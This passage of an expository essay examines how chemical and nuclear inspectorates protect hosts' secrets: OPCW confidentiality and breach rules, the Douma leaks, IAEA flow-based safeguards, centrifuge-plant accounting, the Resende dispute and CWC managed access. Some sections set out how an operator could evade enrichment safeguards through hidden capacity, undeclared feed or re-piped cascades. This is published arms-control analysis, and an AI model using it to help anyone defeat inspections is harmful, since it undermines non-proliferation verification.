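If a host shows inspectors something sensitive during an inspection without classifying it, they must treat it as Highly Protected, the highest level. If they come across something sensitive that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, they must not record it. Papers that inspectors need only during the visit can stay locked up at the plant, in which case they never enter the OPCW's files. Headquarters stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from, as far as effective verification allows.

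OPCW staff of any rank need a work-related reason to see a confidential file. Permission to see Highly Protected material must be in writing and specific to the case. The OPCW records each time someone opens a confidential file. It must also tell a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed designation serves this purpose, and the state can use the time to object. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, however, the state may not remove inspectors from the team.

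Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The Annex also forbids disclosure after employment ends but sets no time limit, so the legal duty outlasts the agreement. This matters when a company expects to use a process for decades.

The system deliberately entitles member states to see one another's declarations, even highly classified ones, so that they can judge for themselves whether others are complying. This is its biggest gap, because a company's declared facts can reach the governments of countries where its competitors are based. Those governments must protect the information at least as well as comparable secrets of their own, and must explain on request how they handle it. How well this works depends on the governments, and the OPCW cannot discipline their officials.

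### What happens after a leak

The OPCW defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever its motive or consequences. Its Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach, or if there is other sufficient indication of one. He begins with a preliminary review. If the evidence is strong enough to continue, he can suspend the employee, stop their pay or cut off their access to files during the investigation. He may also consult representatives of the company, if its government nominates them. An investigation that takes more than three months requires a progress report.

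People directly involved get the full final report, and other member states can ask for a version without the confidential details. If the accused is innocent, the report should include a statement that clears them.

If an employee is guilty, the Director-General applies the staff rules. A former employee has less to lose, but the OPCW can censure them in writing, refuse to ever rehire them, or take away financial entitlements such as money from its provident fund, a staff savings scheme.

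Before an official can be tried or sued, the Director-General normally has to waive the immunity that international officials have for what they do in their jobs. He should consider a waiver only if the breach was serious, it caused damage and he has established who was responsible. A national court must then have jurisdiction and a law that covers the offence. The policy leaves both to the member states, and some of them may have neither.

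A state dissatisfied with the result can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes between a state and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality. The member states appoint its 20 members as individuals, four from each of five regions. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can issue a binding decision only if the dispute is between two states and both consent.

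The commission is still active. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists a November 2022 revision of its operating procedures, and the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) records a session in October 2025. There seems to be no public record of the commission settling a dispute. This could mean that breaches are rare, that states settle them quietly, or that states don't expect much from a body with so little power.

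### What a company could recover

Suppose an inspector sells the pesticide maker's catalyst to a rival. The company can complain to its government, but only the government can oblige the Director-General to investigate. If he finds the inspector guilty and waives immunity, the company might sue the inspector, who probably could not cover the loss. It cannot recover the loss from the OPCW, because the OPCW's Annex rules out the organisation's liability for breaches by its staff. The company could also sue the rival under ordinary trade-secret law, if it can identify the rival and the rival's country has such a law.

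The policy leaves compensation to national law or to separate agreements between the OPCW and individual states. The 1998 US law implementing the Convention lets a company seek damages from the American government for property that OPCW inspectors take or harm that they cause, and lets the government try to recover the money from those responsible. This addresses the chemical industry's worry better than any punishment of the inspector could, because it moves the loss from the company to the state that chose to join the treaty. A company in a country without such a law depends on its government's goodwill for compensation.

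The IAEA's model agreement is a little more generous. Under paragraph 17, the state and the agency settle claims for damage from safeguards according to international law. If they cannot agree, either can take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Only the state can bring such a claim, so the company again depends on its government. The claim would still require proof that the secret leaked through the agency and proof of the secret's value.

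All these procedures begin after a secret has leaked. They may be adequate when the secret is a catalyst that a rival would need years to put into production. They would help an AI developer much less if its model weights leaked, because a rival could be running the model before the Director-General had finished his preliminary review.

### The Russian operation in 2018

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The Russians had parked a hired car at the hotel next door, and in the boot was equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. At the time the OPCW was dealing with the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury, and with a reported chemical attack in Syria. The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory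 at Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. The Dutch expelled the men and, in October, made the case public. Russia said the trip was routine.

The duty of secrecy offered little protection here because it binds the staff, and the officers did not need a dishonest employee. Russia, as a member of the OPCW, had its own duty to protect what it received in confidence, but that duty does not stop a state that is prepared to steal information it was not given. When a state appears responsible for a breach, the breach procedure calls on that state to help resolve the matter and lets the Director-General take it to the Executive Council, where Russia had a seat.

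The OPCW avoided a leak because Dutch intelligence was watching. If the Russian officers had got into the network, the damage would have depended on what they found there. The less conspicuous rules about leaving papers at the plant and keeping names out of files reduce that risk by limiting what an inspectorate holds. There is no sign that the Russians were after industrial secrets, but the OPCW's files on chemical plants would interest any intelligence service seeking them.

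### The Douma leaks

The second case involved insiders. On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that the Syrian army was besieging. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon there. Two months later an internal engineering assessment appeared online. In it, the inspector Ian Henderson considered it more likely that two gas cylinders at the scene had been placed by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. This suggested that the attack had been staged rather than carried out by the Syrian air force. WikiLeaks later published further documents, including an email in which another inspector protested that a draft report misrepresented the evidence.

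The Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an investigation and released its findings in February 2020. The investigators concluded that both inspectors, whom they called A and B, had failed to protect confidential information. Both had left the organisation by then. Arias said that they were not whistle-blowers and that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Inspector A had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had written his assessment without authorisation or full information. Inspector B had left before most of the analysis took place.

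The inspectors disputed this. Henderson told a meeting of UN Security Council members in January 2020 that he had been part of the mission and had worked in Douma. He said that by mid-2018 the team that went to Syria had serious doubts that a chemical attack had happened, and that the final report contradicted what the team had understood at the time. The dissenters complained that managers had left out important evidence, including toxicologists' doubts that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms, and had refused to let the scientists on both sides debate the matter.

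Later evidence favours the OPCW on the main question. In January 2023 its separate team for identifying attackers, which had examined the theory of a staged attack, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. But the breach procedure would have treated the inspectors the same way if they had been right. The definition of a breach covers any unauthorised disclosure, including one that exposes a mistake. An inspector who thinks a published finding is wrong, and whose managers disagree, therefore has no lawful way to tell the public.

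Confidentiality also made the dispute harder to settle. Arias told member states that diverse views had been "expressed, discussed and considered". Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an account of the controversy over Syria's chemical attacks, accepts that privacy in theory let staff speak freely. But it points out that outsiders could not know how the OPCW had turned those views into a single official one, which left room for speculation. Some of the withheld material had to stay secret because witnesses in Syria could have faced reprisals. But the OPCW could have explained at length why it preferred one engineering analysis to another without endangering a witness or revealing anything of commercial value.

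### Secrecy about the inspectorate's own work

A more general objection to the duty of secrecy is that it protects the inspectorate as well as the host, because people who cannot see the evidence struggle to tell a thorough inspection from a careless one. For most countries, the public gets only a standard sentence from the IAEA. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports a single shared conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan, that the items under safeguards there had remained in peaceful use.

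The IAEA's governing board gets a fuller account than the public does, through the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report. When the secretariat submitted *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), it asked the Board to release only the overall statement with its background and summary.

Even the fuller report has become less informative. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, compares three editions. The edition for 2000 showed governments that inspectors had fully met their goal for the amount of checking at six of nine enrichment plants and partly met it at the other three. The edition for 2010 gave less detail, and the one for 2015 gave no such results, though it still listed inspections and included more financial information. FDD acknowledges that this was partly because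 the IAEA had changed how it plans inspections. But the agency still had minimum goals for each facility, and governments could no longer see whether it met them.

Defenders of secrecy usually reply that inspectors need it to get access, since a host that expects to read about its plant in a newspaper will show them as little as it can. Publishing shortfalls can also mislead, because a missed goal may mean only that a camera failed and is not in itself evidence that anyone diverted material. The agency's Board can still release a report on a country when the matter is serious enough, as it did in November 2025 with one on Iran (IAEA, 2025).

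The agency has also become more open about its methods. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff estimate the time a state would need to obtain material for a bomb and direct more inspections at routes that would take two years or less. Outsiders can therefore criticise the method, but they still can't check how well the agency applied it in a particular country.

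The reply is convincing for information about plants, such as designs, operating data and customers. It is much weaker for information about the inspectorate's own performance. The report for 2000 analysed each case in which inspectors had missed their goals without naming the plant or the country, and it is hard to see how this harmed any company. Because there are only nine enrichment plants, a well-informed reader might guess the three where inspectors had missed their goals. That reader would still learn only that an inspection was incomplete, and nothing about how the centrifuges work.

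## Measuring the flow of material instead of the machine

A duty of secrecy covers what inspectors have already seen. In the late 1960s, Wolf Häfele and his group at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany proposed letting inspectors see less. They would measure nuclear material as it entered and left a plant, and the operator could keep them away from the process in between.

The proposal follows from the narrow purpose of safeguards, which is to find out whether uranium or plutonium has gone missing. The IAEA can do this by weighing and analysing the material, without knowing how the machine works, just as an excise officer can measure the spirit leaving a distillery without knowing the recipe.

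### The Karlsruhe scheme

Häfele, Gmelin and colleagues presented the scheme at a conference in Washington in *Safeguards System Studies and Fuel Cycle Analysis* (1968). It starts with containment, which uses walls, gate controls and seals to ensure that material can enter or leave only through known openings. Inspectors then measure the flow at a few agreed strategic points, where measurements are enough to follow the material. Most of these points are at the plant's entrances and exits, so inspectors would leave the "industrially sensitive parts" untouched. If experience showed that inspectors needed to go somewhere else, the parties would agree on another strategic point.

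The Karlsruhe group also wanted a numerical pass mark. Inspectors would be satisfied if the amounts of material going in and coming out matched to within a stated percentage, at a stated level of confidence. The pass mark protects the host as much as the location of the instruments does, because without one an inspector can always ask to see more of the site.

A working plant always contains material, and somebody has to find out how much. Measuring it in every pipe and vessel would mean opening the whole plant, which the group thought inspectors should do rarely and only with the operator's consent. The operator could instead flush the material out past a strategic point, as many plants did once or twice a year anyway. But a theft might then go unnoticed for six to twelve months.

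Häfele and colleagues also tried to calculate how much material the plant held from a mathematical model of each production step. The model matched the real figures fairly well, but they rejected it for inspections because an operator could manipulate how much material each step held, and inspectors would need intimate knowledge of the plant to build the model. The group had more hope for tracers. If an operator feeds in 2 kg an hour and a batch marked with an unusual isotope takes 50 hours to come out, the plant holds about 100 kg, provided the material doesn't mix on the way. Nobody has to look inside the plant, but in 1968 the technique still needed a lot of work.

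The group tested the scheme in a commercial plant at Karlsruhe, where the company ALKEM made plutonium fuel. ALKEM processed 4,909 grams of plutonium during the trial and, at the group's request, secretly removed some of it. The inspectors found 48.4 grams missing, with a standard error of 8.1 grams, so they could state with 95% confidence that at least 35 grams was missing (48.4 minus 1.645 times 8.1). ALKEM had removed 42 grams, less than 1% of the total.

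The result was impressive, but the method was more intrusive in practice than in theory. The plant's layout forced the inspection staff to enter production areas, and three of them had to be there continuously. None of the main instruments was yet tamper-proof. The group drew up a layout for a new plant that could avoid some of these problems by putting the measuring points in the right places.

### From Karlsruhe to the safeguards agreements

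The NPT had adopted the idea a few months before the Washington conference. Its preamble supports research on "safeguarding effectively the flow" of nuclear material with instruments at strategic points. The preamble creates no duty, but paragraph 6 of the model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires the IAEA to make every effort to apply the principle, as far as technology permits. Paragraph 76 limits inspectors on routine visits to the strategic points listed for that plant and to its records.

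The model agreement defines these points as places that, in normal conditions, together provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. An operator can cite "necessary" to object to a camera that adds nothing, and the IAEA can cite "sufficient" to reject a list that leaves an exit unwatched. In a special inspection, the agency can also seek access to other places, with the state's agreement.

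The IAEA divides plants into material balance areas, each with boundaries where inspectors can determine what goes in and out. Under paragraph 46, if the state asks, the agency may also draw a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Suppose a fuel manufacturer has a secret way of heating uranium powder to make pellets. Inspectors could weigh and analyse the powder going into the furnace room and the pellets and scrap coming out, and treat the room as a small plant of its own.

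The IAEA doesn't have to agree, because paragraph 46 says only that such an area "may be established". The room can't be completely secret either, because the IAEA must, by definition, be able to determine the inventory of any material balance area when necessary. The operator may therefore have to empty the furnace now and then. An extra boundary also means more measuring for both sides.

A special area hides how a company does something, but not the amount of uranium or how enriched it is. Those figures had worried West German fuel manufacturers, and only the inspectors' general duty of secrecy protects them.

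### A worked example

The method works much better for an enrichment plant. Suppose the operator feeds in 100 kg of natural uranium, which contains 0.711% uranium-235, and wants a product with 4%. The leftover uranium, called tails, contains 0.3%. The product and tails must together weigh 100 kg and contain all the uranium-235 that went in, so the product weighs 100 × (0.711 − 0.3) / (4 − 0.3), or 11.1 kg.

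| | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100.0 | 0.711% | 0.711 |
| Product | 11.1 | 4% | 0.444 |
| Tails | 88.9 | 0.3% | 0.267 |

An inspector can check every figure in the table with a scale and an analysis of the uranium, without looking at a centrifuge.

The inspector needs to balance both total uranium and uranium-235. If the operator steals 1 kg of product, the total is 1 kg short. If he replaces it with 1 kg of natural uranium from an undeclared source, the total matches again, but about 33 grams of uranium-235 are missing.

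In a real plant, inspectors take the inventory at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and the inventory at the end. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

*Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) calculates how this error grows with the plant's capacity, which is the amount of enriching it can do, measured in tonnes of separative work a year. A 1,000-tonne plant can fuel seven or eight large reactors. If its overall measurement error is 0.2%, the smallest the IAEA expects, the uranium-235 balance has a standard error of 26 kg a year, rising to 236 kg for a 9,000-tonne plant. The IAEA wants to detect a loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. At the larger plant,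 a thief could hide that much in ordinary measurement error.

The material balance can also reveal how much each centrifuge produces. The three streams in the table imply about 59 kg of separative work. An inspector who knows the flows for a whole year can calculate the plant's total output in the same way, then divide it by the number of centrifuges to get the average output of each, which most operators want to keep secret. To learn the number of centrifuges, the inspector has to see the hall or hear it from someone who works there. Accounting figures that seem harmless can therefore become sensitive once inspectors are also allowed inside.

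### What the balance misses

The IAEA can balance only the uranium it knows about. Suppose that the operator in the example secretly brings in another 100 kg of natural uranium, runs it through the same centrifuges, and removes the 11.1 kg of product and 88.9 kg of tails. The declared uranium still balances perfectly. The operator now has enriched uranium that the IAEA has never heard of, and can enrich it further at a hidden plant. (Any attempt to account for an AI developer's computation in this way would have a similar problem with undeclared computers.)

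To enrich uranium secretly, an operator needs spare capacity, so he would have to understate what the plant can do. In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) considered an operator who hides a fifth of a 1,000-tonne plant's capacity. He could make 75 kg of uranium-235, in low-enriched form, in 19 days.

The operator could also rearrange the cascades, the chains of linked centrifuges, to make weapons-grade uranium. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) works through this for a plant of 4,000 tonnes with eight units of ten cascades each. In one unit, the operator re-pipes nine cascades to enrich uranium from 5% to about 34%. The tenth cascade then enriches their product to 94%. The other seven units keep making the 5% uranium that feeds the nine cascades.

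Goldston and colleagues estimated that the plant could make 17 "significant quantities" of weapons-grade uranium in a month if it already had ten days' production of 5% uranium in store. The IAEA uses this term for roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which it sets at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the operator removed the weapons-grade uranium, the yearly balance would eventually show a large loss, but the state could have built bombs by then.

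Centrifuge plants hold very little uranium for their size. Goldston and colleagues assumed about 20 grams per centrifuge, including the uranium in the pipes. The 80,000 centrifuges in their example would then hold 1.6 tonnes, while about 6,000 tonnes of natural uranium pass through in a year. An inspector can therefore almost ignore the uranium inside the plant when comparing what enters with what leaves. But the small amount also means that a rearranged cascade fills with more highly enriched gas very quickly. The operator would probably spend longer changing the pipes than waiting for the enrichment to rise.

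### Short visits to the cascade hall

By 1980 the countries with centrifuge technology had to decide how much of their centrifuge halls to show inspectors. That November, six of them began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom. They were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three Urenco countries: Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes the aim as credible safeguards that would protect sensitive information and put little burden on the operator.

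In early 1983 the project settled on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls, checking cylinders of uranium gas and checking that the flows balanced. They could also ask to enter a hall, during a routine inspection or on a random day without warning, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes, the participants expected 4 to 12 such visits a year, in addition to 12 to 15 routine visits outside the halls.

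The two-hour delay gives the operator time to protect a small secret by covering a dismantled centrifuge or clearing drawings off a desk. It is much too short to hide a large violation, because the operator would have to re-pipe a set of cascades, remove the highly enriched uranium and put everything back. The limit on visits also means that an inspector sees the hall a few times a year and can't watch the machines day after day.

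Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, notes that negotiated procedures protect the operator's proprietary information during the visit. Typically they set the route in advance, and escorts accompany the inspectors. Without seeing inside a centrifuge, the inspectors may compare the pipes and valves with the design information, check seals and take agreed measurements. They can also look for new connections between cascades, or for unusually small cylinders. An ordinary product cylinder holds about 2.5 tonnes, but one for highly enriched uranium holds only about 25 kg, because a large amount in one place could start a chain reaction.

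*Gamma techniques for IAEA* (International Atomic Energy Agency) *safeguards*, a conference abstract, reports that the project also recommended a simple radiation measurement that shows only whether the gas is below 20% uranium-235, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. The six countries wanted the same approach to apply to everyone with the technology, which also addressed West Germany's old complaint about unequal commercial risk.

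The 1983 agreement did not include environmental sampling, which the IAEA introduced in the 1990s in the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles of uranium and measures their enrichment. When uranium gas escapes from a pipe, it reacts with moisture in the air and leaves such particles behind. If an operator has made weapons-grade uranium, inspectors may therefore find traces of it near any joint he has opened, even if the pipes are back in their original places.

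Swipes may pick up particles from earlier, legitimate work at the site, so inspectors need to know its history. A cloth could in principle also pick up traces of the materials the machines are made of, and the operator then has to trust the laboratory to examine only the uranium. Swipes are also little use for detecting undeclared feed, because if the operator of a plant that is supposed to make 4% uranium secretly makes more of it, the particles look normal.

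### Closing the gap for undeclared feed

The Hexapartite project did not address undeclared feed, and according to Boyer, Gordon and Jo, the IAEA did not seriously work on the problem until 2005. They proposed that the operator record every cylinder's weight, enrichment, and times of connection and disconnection in a secure computer, the "mailbox", without knowing when inspectors would next arrive. At a random inspection, inspectors would compare the connected cylinders with the mailbox records. Cameras would stop the operator from secretly removing an undeclared cylinder after learning that inspectors were coming.

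The operator who needs 19 days to make 75 kg of uranium-235 will avoid the two weeks of the annual inventory, when he knows inspectors will be there. That leaves 351 days. A single random inspection has a 19 in 351 chance of catching undeclared cylinders. The chance that at least one of 13 inspections catches them is 1 − (1 − 19/351)¹³, or just over 50%. An operator who cheats more slowly has to keep the undeclared cylinders connected for longer, so fewer inspections would give the same chance.

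The main burden on the operator is delay. For inspectors to check the declared uranium as well, enough cylinders must still be on site when they arrive. With six random inspections a year, the operator would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days, but with 18 inspections only 11 days. Boyer, Gordon and Jo thought that 10 to 14 inspections a year would be tolerable for both sides. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues reported that by 2010 the IAEA was introducing a new model approach with random inspections and mailboxes.

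Instruments can do some of the inspectors' work. Goldston and colleagues describe monitors that clamp onto the main pipes outside the cascade hall and measure the enrichment of the gas inside to within a few per cent. Together with scales under the cylinders, these monitors would let the IAEA compare the uranium entering and leaving each unit almost continuously. If the operator took a unit out of normal service to make weapons-grade uranium, the flow through its main pipes would stop and the IAEA would notice.

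Goldston and colleagues also identify two weaknesses. The scales belong to the operator, so the IAEA doesn't fully control the data. The operator could also say that the unit was down for maintenance, which is often true. Somebody would then have to visit the hall, unless other instruments showed that the pipes were unchanged. These could be remotely monitored seals on the ports that an operator would use to re-pipe the cascades, or detectors for hydrogen fluoride, which forms when uranium gas leaks into the air.

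More frequent measurements can also reveal more of the operator's secrets. A yearly total shows the plant's average performance, but a continuous record also shows when units fail and how quickly they recover. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues treat these flow data as proprietary and say that any system using them would have to protect them. The Karlsruhe group had hoped that instruments would gradually replace inspectors, but data from a good enough instrument can also reveal details of the process.

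### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil tested how much of a cascade hall a host country could hide from inspectors. The state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges the navy had designed. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil maintained that its centrifuge had two magnetic bearings where others had one, and that this gave it a large commercial advantage. A magnetic bearing holds the spinning rotor without touching it, which reduces friction and wear.

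Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would not be enough to shield the sensitive parts before an unannounced visit. The fear was reasonable, because the Hexapartite delay works when staff can put the secret away, and these parts were attached to every centrifuge in the hall. The company therefore put up panels around the machines.

The IAEA wanted to see more, but in April Brazil prevented its inspectors from viewing much of the plant, and the dispute lasted through the summer. Inspectors returned on 19 October and reportedly saw pipes and valves, but not other parts of the centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*. They visited again on 16 November, and on 25 November the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow credible inspections while protecting "commercial sensitivity".

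Under the apparent compromise, as Squassoni and Fite describe it, Brazil could cover the bearings in the first module, which was to have four cascades, but would have to redesign the casings for later modules. A casing that conceals the bearing makes a panel unnecessary, so inspectors could look at the whole hall and the pipework without seeing the one part Brazil wanted to hide. The IAEA also planned extra seals and surveillance where gas entered and left the cascades.

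Palmer and Milhollin (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, thought Brazil was more likely to be hiding where its centrifuge design came from than protecting a trade secret. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, the German engineer who sold centrifuge designs to Iraq. Palmer and Milhollin cited evidence that he and other experts had helped the Brazilian programme. An inspector who knew Urenco's machines might have recognised one of its designs. There were also rumours that the technology came from Pakistan, although Brazil's science minister insisted that it was entirely Brazilian.

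The commercial case had weak points too. Some critics said Urenco had tried a similar bearing and dropped it as inefficient. Outsiders could not check Brazil's claims about performance because the machine was secret. The plant also had doubtful economics and no plans to export fuel for another decade. But a company may want to protect a design before it has customers, and it may overestimate what the design is worth. ElBaradei and Brazil's ambassador for disarmament, Sérgio de Queiroz Duarte, both treated the commercial concern as genuine.

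Brazil may well have had both motives. A centrifuge can combine a borrowed rotor with a home-made bearing, and the same panel hides both. The evidence for borrowing is suggestive but circumstantial, and none of it indicates that Brazil intended to make a bomb. Palmer and Milhollin themselves saw little evidence of such an intention.

What else the panel covers matters more to the IAEA's uranium accounts than why the bearing is hidden. In October, before the settlement, Palmer and Milhollin warned that an operator could connect centrifuges to a secret supply of uranium behind a screen, and that the amount unaccounted for could be considerable in a plant of this size. Their objection is strong against a screen that hides the pipes, but much weaker against a cover over a bearing, because nobody can feed uranium into a cascade through a bearing. Even if only the bearing is covered, an operator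 could still understate the plant's capacity, because inspectors do not measure how much each centrifuge can enrich.

Brazil already had a precedent for its request, because the IAEA had let the navy shield a group of centrifuges at a smaller pilot plant for several years. *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal and Williams, 2004) accepted that few people seriously suspected Brazil of seeking a weapon, but criticised the US government for leaving the dispute to Brazil and the IAEA. Critics worried that Iran would now ask for the same shielding. Their worry was reasonable, because an inspectorate can't easily refuse one member a cover that it has allowed another, but it can insist on the same conditions, including a clear view of the pipes.

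The IAEA still inspects Resende together with ABACC, the agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. ABACC sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants, so Argentina, Brazil's former nuclear rival, helps inspect Resende. The two agencies share much of the work, but the IAEA has to reach its own conclusions. The plant's detailed inspection procedures are confidential. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the approach in Brazil differed from the Hexapartite one, but they did not explain how. There also seems to be no public confirmation that the later centrifuges received the redesigned casings.

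## Managed access and what the host owes in return

Brazil and the IAEA agreed on what inspectors would see at the Resende plant through negotiations over that plant alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a general rule for such cases, called managed access, which also sets out what the host owes inspectors in return for anything it hides.

The fullest version of the rule is in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Part X gives the host a right to protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons. In return, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can. If it gives less than full access to a place, activity or piece of information, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion some other way. It must make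 the same effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It may not use these protections to conceal a breach of the Convention.

If inspectors ask to open a locked cabinet full of contracts and the host only says no, it has refused access. Under managed access, the host can still say no, but it must then offer an alternative, such as opening the door far enough to show that the cabinet holds only paper, or letting an inspector wipe the handle for traces of chemicals. The inspectors judge whether the alternative answers their question. The host owes "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them, but even an honest host can offer everything it is willing to offer and still leave them unsure.

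### How a challenge inspection would run

A challenge inspection starts with a request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council. The requesting state names the country, the point of entry (usually an airport) and the type of site, and sets out its suspicion and the information behind it. It can withhold the exact location at first. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour and tell the host which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to land. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection.

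Inspectors may not come from the accusing or the accused state, but the accusing state can propose an observer, who sees whatever the host agrees to show. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings throughout, so a company should assume that some of what the inspectors learn will reach the accusing government within hours.

The requesting state draws a line around the site, at least ten metres outside any building or security fence it wants to include. If the host objects, it has 24 hours from the team's arrival in the country to propose another line. The new line must contain the whole of the requested area, so the host can't use it to exclude a building from the inspection. The host can gain time by objecting, because the two sides may negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. If they still disagree, the host's line is used, but the host must let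 the inspectors into the area originally requested.

The latest times for a site that the host has never declared are as follows.

| Hours after the team lands | Step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The host learns which site it is (minimum notice) |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested line or proposes another |
| 36 | The team reaches the site and starts watching the exits |
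| 108 | The team goes in |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A host that uses all the time allowed therefore has five days between learning the location and letting anyone in. Declared chemical plants have much less time. The team must be at the boundary within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing there can delay the team by at most three hours.

While they wait, the inspectors can work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the line. They can take samples of air, soil and waste water, and point instruments inwards. They can also check vehicles that leave, subject to managed access as in a building, but they may not search people or private cars on the way out. This restriction matters much more when the evidence could fit in a pocket than when it is a tonne of chemicals.

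The team has 84 hours inside. It must begin with the least intrusive methods it thinks will work and discard any irrelevant information it collects. The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning. The host then sees a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated confidential facts out of the version that circulates. A host can keep a room covered, but the report must still assess how much access and cooperation the host gave and whether that was enough for the inspectors to do their job.

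### What the host may cover

Part X lists examples of permitted measures. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether chemicals on the Convention's schedules, or their breakdown products, are present. In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

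The host may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, and see only those. How well this works depends on how widely a violation is spread. If inspectors may pick ten rooms in a 40-room building and five rooms contain something forbidden, they have a 78% chance of opening at least one of the five. If only one room does, the chance is 25%. Random selection therefore suits a depot with hundreds of similar bunkers, where a militarily useful stock would fill several, but it is a poor way to check a single room named in the accusation.

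The host can also lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Part X mentions both and allows other methods. The team and the host would have to improvise, and it would help if someone on each side knew what a chemical engineer can learn from looking at a pipe.

### An invented case at a drug plant

Suppose one country accuses another of making an ingredient for a nerve agent at a drug company's plant. The company has never had to declare the plant. In one hall it makes a cancer drug in a reactor of its own design, and competitors would pay to learn the vessel's shape, the catalyst and the temperature at each stage.

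Before inspectors enter, a company might put a sheet over the reactor, switch off the control room screens, lock up the batch records and cover the labels on the catalyst drums. Each measure protects a real secret, but together they would leave the inspectors with almost nothing to inspect.

The host therefore has to offer more. It lets one inspector, a chemical engineer, into the hall. Staff lift the bottom of the sheet so she can count the pipes into and out of the reactor and follow each one to a tank. She takes samples from the tanks and the floor drain. The team tests them only for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. The company also shows purchase records for its raw materials, with the prices and suppliers blacked out, and the weights of what entered and left the hall over the past year. Elsewhere on the site, her colleagues look for the sealed ventilation, waste treatment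 and protective suits that people handling nerve agents would need.

If all the pipes lead to tanks the inspectors have sampled, the tests find nothing suspicious, and the weight of material entering the hall roughly matches the weight leaving it, the inspectors can report that they found no evidence for the accusation and that the hall appeared to be making what the company said. They can do this without learning the shape of the reactor, the catalyst or the temperatures.

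The inspectors couldn't say that nobody had ever made the ingredient there, because the host had five days to clean. The restricted test also couldn't rule out a new poison that isn't on the schedules. The Convention bans those too. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers unknown and future toxic chemicals as well as the listed ones. If the accusation concerned an unlisted agent, the inspectors would have to ask for a different test, and the company would have more to lose.

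Suppose the company won't lift the sheet, won't allow a sample from the drain and offers no alternative. The inspectors have not found a violation, but they can't clear the plant either, and they should report that the host's conduct is the reason.

### The trials behind the text

Governments tried out inspections for several years before they agreed on these rules. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections that the host could not refuse, when few people expected the Soviet Union to accept them. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987, and Western governments then had to think harder about foreign inspectors visiting their own secret sites.

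Britain responded with a series of practice challenge inspections at its own military sites, in which officials played the inspectors and the staff tried to protect their secrets. It reported the results to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that was negotiating the treaty. The broad finding was that even very sensitive sites could admit inspectors without giving away much, provided the staff had prepared and could negotiate over each room. These exercises strongly influenced the idea of managed access.

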